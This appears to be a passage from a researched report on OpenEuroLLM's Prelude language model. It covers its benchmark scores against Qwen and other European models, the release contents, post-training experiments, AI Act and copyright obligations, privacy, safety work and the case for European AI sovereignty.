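Several of the multilingual tests are also translations from English. In MultiSynt's own experiments, tests of this kind appeared to favour models trained on translated text, and Prelude's training data includes MultiSynt. This could help explain why Prelude keeps up with Qwen on the multilingual average but not on the German one, though the two sets of tests differ in other ways too. The consortium also published detailed results for Norwegian and Finnish. The Norwegian results are better for checking for this effect because so many Norwegian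 tests were written by people in Norway.

All of these are tests of base models, while most people use models that have had post-training. The gap between Qwen and its open rivals is much larger there. *JudgeArena* (2026) presents the consortium's tool for comparing chat models, in which one language model judges the answers of others. Scores run from 0 to 1, and are presumably the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed opponent. These are the results for difficult requests in Polish and Ukrainian:

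| Chat model | Polish | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning before it answers) | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (also reasoning) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Qwen scored about twenty times as high as EuroLLM in both languages, even though EuroLLM was built specifically for European languages. Reasoning doesn't account for much of this gap, since Olmo 3 7B Think also reasons. Some of it may come from the base models, but post-training probably matters a great deal, and OpenEuroLLM has yet to finish it. A Polish company choosing between Prelude and Qwen can't learn much from how close their base models are.

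### What outsiders can download

OpenEuroLLM released Prelude under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification. The parameters take up about 18 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single large graphics card. The release also includes:

- checkpoints from during training and from just before and after annealing;
- the training data from before the annealing phase;
- the code, settings and logs of the training run;
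- the evaluation results, with the code for running the tests.

In early December, the consortium had not released the instruction-following version of the model and was still preparing the annealing data for publication. That data covers only a fifth of the training run but probably has the most influence per token. GeekRadar points out that nobody can yet reconstruct the whole run from the published data.

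OpenEuroLLM's *Initial Training Data Catalogue* (2025) left open whether the datasets it listed were legally suitable for release. The consortium has now released most of Prelude's training data. It describes the rest as "still being packed", which suggests a technical delay, but the model will not be fully open, as promised, until that data is released.

Even so, researchers can already do things with Prelude that they can't do with Qwen. GeekRadar gives the example of a lab that finds the final model making fewer grammatical mistakes in Norwegian but getting more names wrong. With only the finished model, the lab would be stuck. With the checkpoints, it can find out when the problem began and then look in the logs for changes at that point. (It would still need an experiment to establish the cause.)

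To help with this kind of work, OpenEuroLLM published each July checkpoint's continuations of four unfinished sentences in all 36 languages. One is the opening of a fairy tale, for which the team used each language's traditional phrase instead of translating "Once upon a time".

Faisal's summary calls Prelude "Europe's first fully open AI model", which is wrong, since Apertus came out in 2025. It is OpenEuroLLM's first.

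### Teaching it to follow instructions

OpenEuroLLM began working on post-training well before Prelude was finished. By May 2026 it had translated Dolci, the instruction data for Olmo 3, and published more than 5 million translated examples. It then used the translations to train Olmo 3 and one of its own 9-billion-parameter trial models. The names of the trained models suggest that it compared mixes with 25 and 75 per cent English. Training two base models on the same examples helps show whether a weakness comes from the instruction data or the base model.

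*oellm-9b-256k-sft* describes a separate experiment in which the developer birgermoell fine-tuned an unfinished, long-context version of Prelude on LUMI, using multilingual instructions in passages of at most 4,096 tokens. The experiment tested whether training on short passages would damage the model's ability to use long ones. For the test, birgermoell hid a passphrase made of ordinary words in up to 262,000 tokens of filler and asked the model to repeat it.

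The model found the passphrase in all 40 trials, which covered eight text lengths and five positions in the text. At the two longest lengths, it never answered with only the passphrase, as instructed. With random codes instead of words, it succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials at the shorter lengths but in all 15 at the longer ones. There is no obvious reason why more filler would help, and with five trials per length, the difference may be partly chance. Finding one odd sentence in repetitive filler is also much easier than understanding a long contract.

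The model was much worse at most other things. On 1,368 multilingual test questions it scored 23.2 per cent overall. It then went through a second stage of training, which used about 192,000 pairs of exam answers to teach it to prefer the better answer in each pair. birgermoell, in *oellm-9b-256k-simpo*, reports that this made things worse:

| Test | After instruction training | After preference training |
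|---|---|---|
| Overall | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| Following instructions | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| Answering from a given text | 58.6% | 53.9% |
| Reasoning and mathematics | 5.9% | 0.0% |

These scores are weak evidence of how good the official assistant will be, because the two stages started from an unfinished model and together used fewer than 300 GPU hours, compared with roughly a million for Prelude itself. They do show that post-training takes more than running a standard recipe on many translated examples. As of 5 December, OpenEuroLLM still listed its own post-trained version as work in progress.

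### The 32B model

The consortium has also started on a 32-billion-parameter model, which it describes as "in its opening bars". The second tokenizer is meant for the project's "flagship models", so the 32B model will probably handle Georgian properly.

If the consortium trains the 32B model on another ten trillion tokens, the run would take about 4 million GPU hours on chips like Leonardo's, based on MultiSynt's planning rate. That is around two-fifths of the large award from December 2025, and more than five months on 1,024 GPUs. The final models are due in almost 14 months, which leaves time for one such run and perhaps a second if the first goes wrong. But the final dataset isn't due until July 2027, so the 32B model may be another intermediate step.

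## The AI Act, safety and European independence in AI

OpenEuroLLM promised at its launch that its models would comply with EU law. The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and Prelude is such a model. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission's AI Office received its full investigation and enforcement powers a year later, as the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL notes. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this grace period doesn't cover Prelude because it came out in December 2026.

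### What the law requires

Article 53 of the Act gives the developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

- to write technical documentation of the model's design, training and testing, and show it to the AI Office on request;
- to give companies that build on the model the information they need about its abilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template.

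Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the parameters and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Prelude seems to qualify, so only the copyright policy and the summary remain. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must also test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

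Both categories depend on how much computation went into training. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For Prelude:

6 × 9.1 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

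That is more than five times the lower threshold and about an eighteenth of the higher one. The planned 32B model would reach the higher threshold only after training on about 52 trillion tokens. At MultiSynt's planning rate, that run would take about 21 million GPU hours on chips like Leonardo's, more than the consortium's awards combined. OpenEuroLLM is therefore unlikely to face the systemic-risk duties.

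According to the guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is normally the legal provider of its model. Charles University would therefore be responsible for Prelude and could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. A company that fine-tunes Prelude takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. That threshold would be nearly 400,000 GPU hours on Leonardo, so hardly any company will reach it.

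The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the changes strengthened the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models but postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Mondaq confirms that the timetable for general-purpose models' duties did not change.

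The delay weakens one of Hajič's selling points for now. He had told Meyer that open models would be essential for high-risk uses because companies would have so much to report to the authorities. But OpenEuroLLM's final models are due just two months after the new date, by which time companies will need that information.

### Copyright

The two remaining duties both concern training data. OpenEuroLLM has published far more about its data than the law requires, though perhaps not in the required form. In the July 2025 data catalogue, Oepen and colleagues committed the project to the measures in the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, especially those on respecting opt-outs from web crawling. OpenEuroLLM's announcement of Prelude links to most of the training data, but not to a copyright policy or a summary in the official template.

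Both should be easy to write, since most of the facts are already public. But the duties apply from the day of release, and the training report that is to cover "regulatory compliance" isn't due until 31 January 2028. The consortium could hardly claim the Act's exemption for models made solely for research, because Prelude's licence allows commercial use.

In the online debate *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, one contributor expected developers to describe their data in whatever way gave them the least hassle and legal exposure. OpenEuroLLM has done the opposite, even though publishing copyrighted text is legally riskier than training on it.

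Developers who train on copyrighted web pages in the EU rely on two exceptions for text and data mining in the 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 lets research organisations mine anything they can lawfully access. Article 4 extends this to everyone, including companies, but lets copyright holders opt out.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026), in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, interviewed people from OpenEuroLLM and six other projects. They report that OpenEuroLLM relies on Article 3 but tries to respect opt-outs anyway. It uses only existing web crawls, because its budget doesn't cover licences or its own crawling. Common Crawl, one of the main sources, follows robots.txt, a file website owners can use to keep crawlers away. For some older HPLT text, the consortium later removed sites whose owners had blocked crawlers.

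This doesn't catch every opt-out. Some owners state theirs only in a site's terms of use, and the same article may appear on another site with no restriction. One interviewee estimated that checking written notices would use a significant part of a project's computing budget.

It is also unclear whether OpenEuroLLM relies on Article 3. Drabczyk and Tarkowski quote an unnamed interviewee whose project follows Article 4 because the Digital Europe Programme requires commercially usable results. OpenEuroLLM is the only project they describe as having that funding, so the interviewee was probably talking about it. Which article applies makes little difference to the training data if the consortium respects opt-outs either way. But Article 4 doesn't let developers keep the data once the mining is over, which is hard to reconcile with publishing it.

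Even Article 3 may not allow publishing data. It lets researchers keep copies to verify their results, and one interviewee had hoped this would justify sharing data for replication, but lawyers considered the argument too weak. MultiSynt raises another problem, because publishing a translation of a copyrighted article normally requires permission too.

HPLT and OpenEuroLLM have published their data despite the copyright risk. That risk is probably modest, since much of the same text is already in other public datasets, but a developer that keeps its data secret is harder to sue. EU copyright law therefore discourages openness, even though the AI Act encourages it with an exemption.

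### Personal data

Hajič's answer to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was to delete people's names from the text, which he called pseudonymisation. Legally, pseudonymised data is still personal data, because someone with additional information could link it back to a person. For example, a paragraph about the mayor of a named village identifies her even if her name is deleted.

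The software also has to find the names first. HPLT (2024) reported in slides from January 2024 that many languages had little or no suitable text for training name-recognition software, and that this software marked names wrongly or mixed them up. The protection is therefore likely to be weakest in the small languages that OpenEuroLLM particularly wants to help.

Deleting every name would also leave the model unable to answer a Czech pupil's questions about Václav Havel. OpenEuroLLM plans to share its anonymisation tools, but its announcement of Prelude doesn't mention removing names. The law may change too, as amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case wrote about the AI Act changes in the summer.

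### Safety work

One of the project's stated goals is to publish more evaluations in all the official EU languages, "including AI safety and alignment with the AI Act". The commitment is voluntary, because the Act doesn't require safety tests for a model of Prelude's size. Jadidi of Aleph Alpha told Meyer that the neglect of smaller languages made it harder to judge how safe and accurate models were in a local context. These evaluations may be the project's most useful contribution to safety, since a good test of whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Latvian, for example, would also work on American and Chinese models.

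The results that OpenEuroLLM highlighted at Prelude's release did not cover safety. The evaluation report due at the end of the project is to include "regulatory aspects".

Prelude has had no safety training. If someone types the first half of instructions for something dangerous, the model will try to write a plausible second half. OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot without further training and safeguards, or for high-stakes decisions. The added danger to the public is probably small because stronger open-weight models are already available.

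The consortium hasn't explained in the announcement which requests the instruction-following version will refuse or how the team will test it. The translated Dolci data gives some indication, since Ai2's instruction data includes examples of refusing harmful requests. If OpenEuroLLM uses those examples, Prelude will learn to refuse the kinds of requests that an American institute chose. It would then need testing in each language, because a model that refuses a request in English may still answer it in Maltese.

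Refusals will mainly protect ordinary users, such as a teenager asking about self-harm. They won't stop a determined person, who can remove them with further training or use the base model.

### The case for a European model

AI sovereignty is the ability of a country or region to build, run and control AI without depending on foreign suppliers. In remarks published by MŠMT, the Czech education ministry, Hajič argued that open models would contribute to Europe's digital sovereignty, make its companies more competitive, help public institutions provide services, and preserve Europe's languages and cultures. He told TechCrunch that he would consider a good model built in Europe a success even if it wasn't the best. Lukáš Kačena, the Czech government's envoy for AI, expressed a similar view in September 2026. According to the headline of his interview, Czech Radio's *Česko chce AI Gigafactory,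 ve hře je i jazykový model* (2026), he thinks a language model needn't be top-class as long as it is "ours".

One good argument for this is that it protects against dependence on foreign suppliers. A hospital that sends its notes to an American AI service depends on that company's prices and on American politics. If it runs a downloaded model on its own servers, nobody abroad can switch it off, though this is just as true of a downloaded Chinese model such as Qwen.

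Prelude's advantage over Qwen is therefore narrower. Researchers can inspect most of Prelude's training data, and Europeans could build a successor if Alibaba stopped publishing its models. A public project also has a reason to support Maltese, which companies may neglect because too few of their customers speak it.

The insurance is worth less if the model can't do the job. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed the Act's systemic-risk threshold in 2023, and Prelude is still far below it. In the consortium's own comparison of chat models, the Chinese model Qwen was far ahead of the European models other than Prelude in Polish and Ukrainian. A small model may be enough for sorting letters or summarising meetings, but a company that uses the best American models to write its software would lose a great deal by switching to Prelude.

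#### Which dependencies matter

Much of what went into Prelude came from outside Europe, but some of these dependencies no longer matter now that anyone can download the model.

The Chinese design matters least. Any political censorship in Qwen would be in its parameters, which OpenEuroLLM didn't use.

AMD's ownership of Silo AI, which co-leads the project, doesn't threaten Prelude either, because AMD can't take back a model that anyone may copy. But AMD could affect the next model by moving Silo AI's researchers to other work.

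Chips are a more serious problem. The French company Bull supplied Leonardo, but with Nvidia graphics processors and Intel central processors, as Sedlák points out. LUMI uses AMD's chips. If the United States restricted exports, Europe could keep using the machines it has but would struggle to replace or expand them. Prelude would keep running, but the consortium's successors would have trouble training much larger models.

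Nvidia's data creates a different kind of dependency because its influence remains in the model. Nvidia's filters determined which English web pages MultiSynt could translate, so a model trained on the translations may write decent Slovene but mostly cover the topics people write about in English.

Even German developers face this problem. Hartel and Dürr of Aleph Alpha list six open German datasets totaling about 1.94 trillion tokens, fewer than they need to train their models. Nearly a third of those tokens (617 billion) are machine translations of two English collections.

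One of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees thought OpenEuroLLM was "basically doomed for a long time" because it couldn't get enough national data. That seems too pessimistic about the model as a whole, but Europe could do better than its competitors at getting such data. The developers of GAMS, a Slovenian family of models, negotiated with their national library for two years. In June 2026 they reached an agreement that opens the library's digitised collection, including copyrighted works, to model development. An American company can't get that text by crawling the web, and neither can OpenEuroLLM, which has no budget for licences.

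### Other European routes

Several other European developers have made different choices:

| Model | Developer | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | Unbabel and several universities | A smaller group trains from scratch on EuroHPC machines |
| Apertus | Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Fully open models from one country's public institutions |
| TildeOpen | Tilde, a Latvian company | A 30B base model for others to adapt to their own languages |
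| Soofi | A German consortium funded by the economics ministry | Models for industry, in close cooperation with Nvidia |
| EU Institutional LLM | The Commission's translation service | Further training of an existing Mistral model |
| Mistral's models | Mistral, a French company | A business that sells access and publishes some parameters |

Apertus is the most awkward comparison for OpenEuroLLM. Switzerland released these fully open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in 2025, so building a fully open European model evidently didn't require 20 partners. TildeOpen, which Tilde trained on the LUMI supercomputer, also came out before Prelude. According to LUMI, Tilde developed the model in line with the AI Act and the Code of Practice, and companies and governments can run it on their own machines. Like OpenEuroLLM, Soofi relies on Nvidia's Nemotron datasets.

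The Commission's translators took a cheaper route. They started with Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral had published in 2023, trained it further on the EU's own professionally translated documents, and released the resulting model in July 2026. It beat the original in every language on a test made from EU texts, and it already runs the Commission's document summariser, as Slator reports. This approach works very well for a public body that needs a tool soon. But the translators can't inspect the data on which Mistral trained Mixtral, and they can do this again only while somebody keeps publishing good models.

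#### What public money should buy

Drabczyk and Tarkowski would put shared data first, through a public training corpus and a legal right to share data for research. Their best evidence is HPLT, which spent its €6 million budget refining web text that others may not be legally free to use, so each project has to repeat the work. A good corpus would also remain useful after any particular model is out of date. However, most of their interviewees build models and would benefit from looser rules. Authors and publishers might reasonably ask why their work should subsidise a model that anyone can use commercially.

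The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch model, instead pay for their text by sharing revenue with the organisations that supply it, which has brought in better data. They charge companies for using the model, and believe that Dutch competition law prevents them from giving away publicly funded AI because this would hurt competition. That is a serious objection to OpenEuroLLM's approach, since a free model could take customers from Mistral, whose success arguably matters more to European independence. But charging for GPT-NL means a small company can't simply download it and build a business on it.

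The Czech government also wants to invest in computing. It is competing for one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", a data centre that would cost about 100 billion crowns, most of it private money. The state would pay 500 million crowns a year, while OpenEuroLLM's entire budget averages less than 300 million a year. The data centre could run whichever model turns out to be best, but building it would probably mean buying a great many American chips.

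The Commission is also paying for another model. In July 2026 it selected a consortium called EUROPA to develop an open-source model for all 24 official EU languages, which is much the same task as OpenEuroLLM's. The overlap is less wasteful than it would be between two closed projects, because EUROPA can start from OpenEuroLLM's code, training logs and published data.
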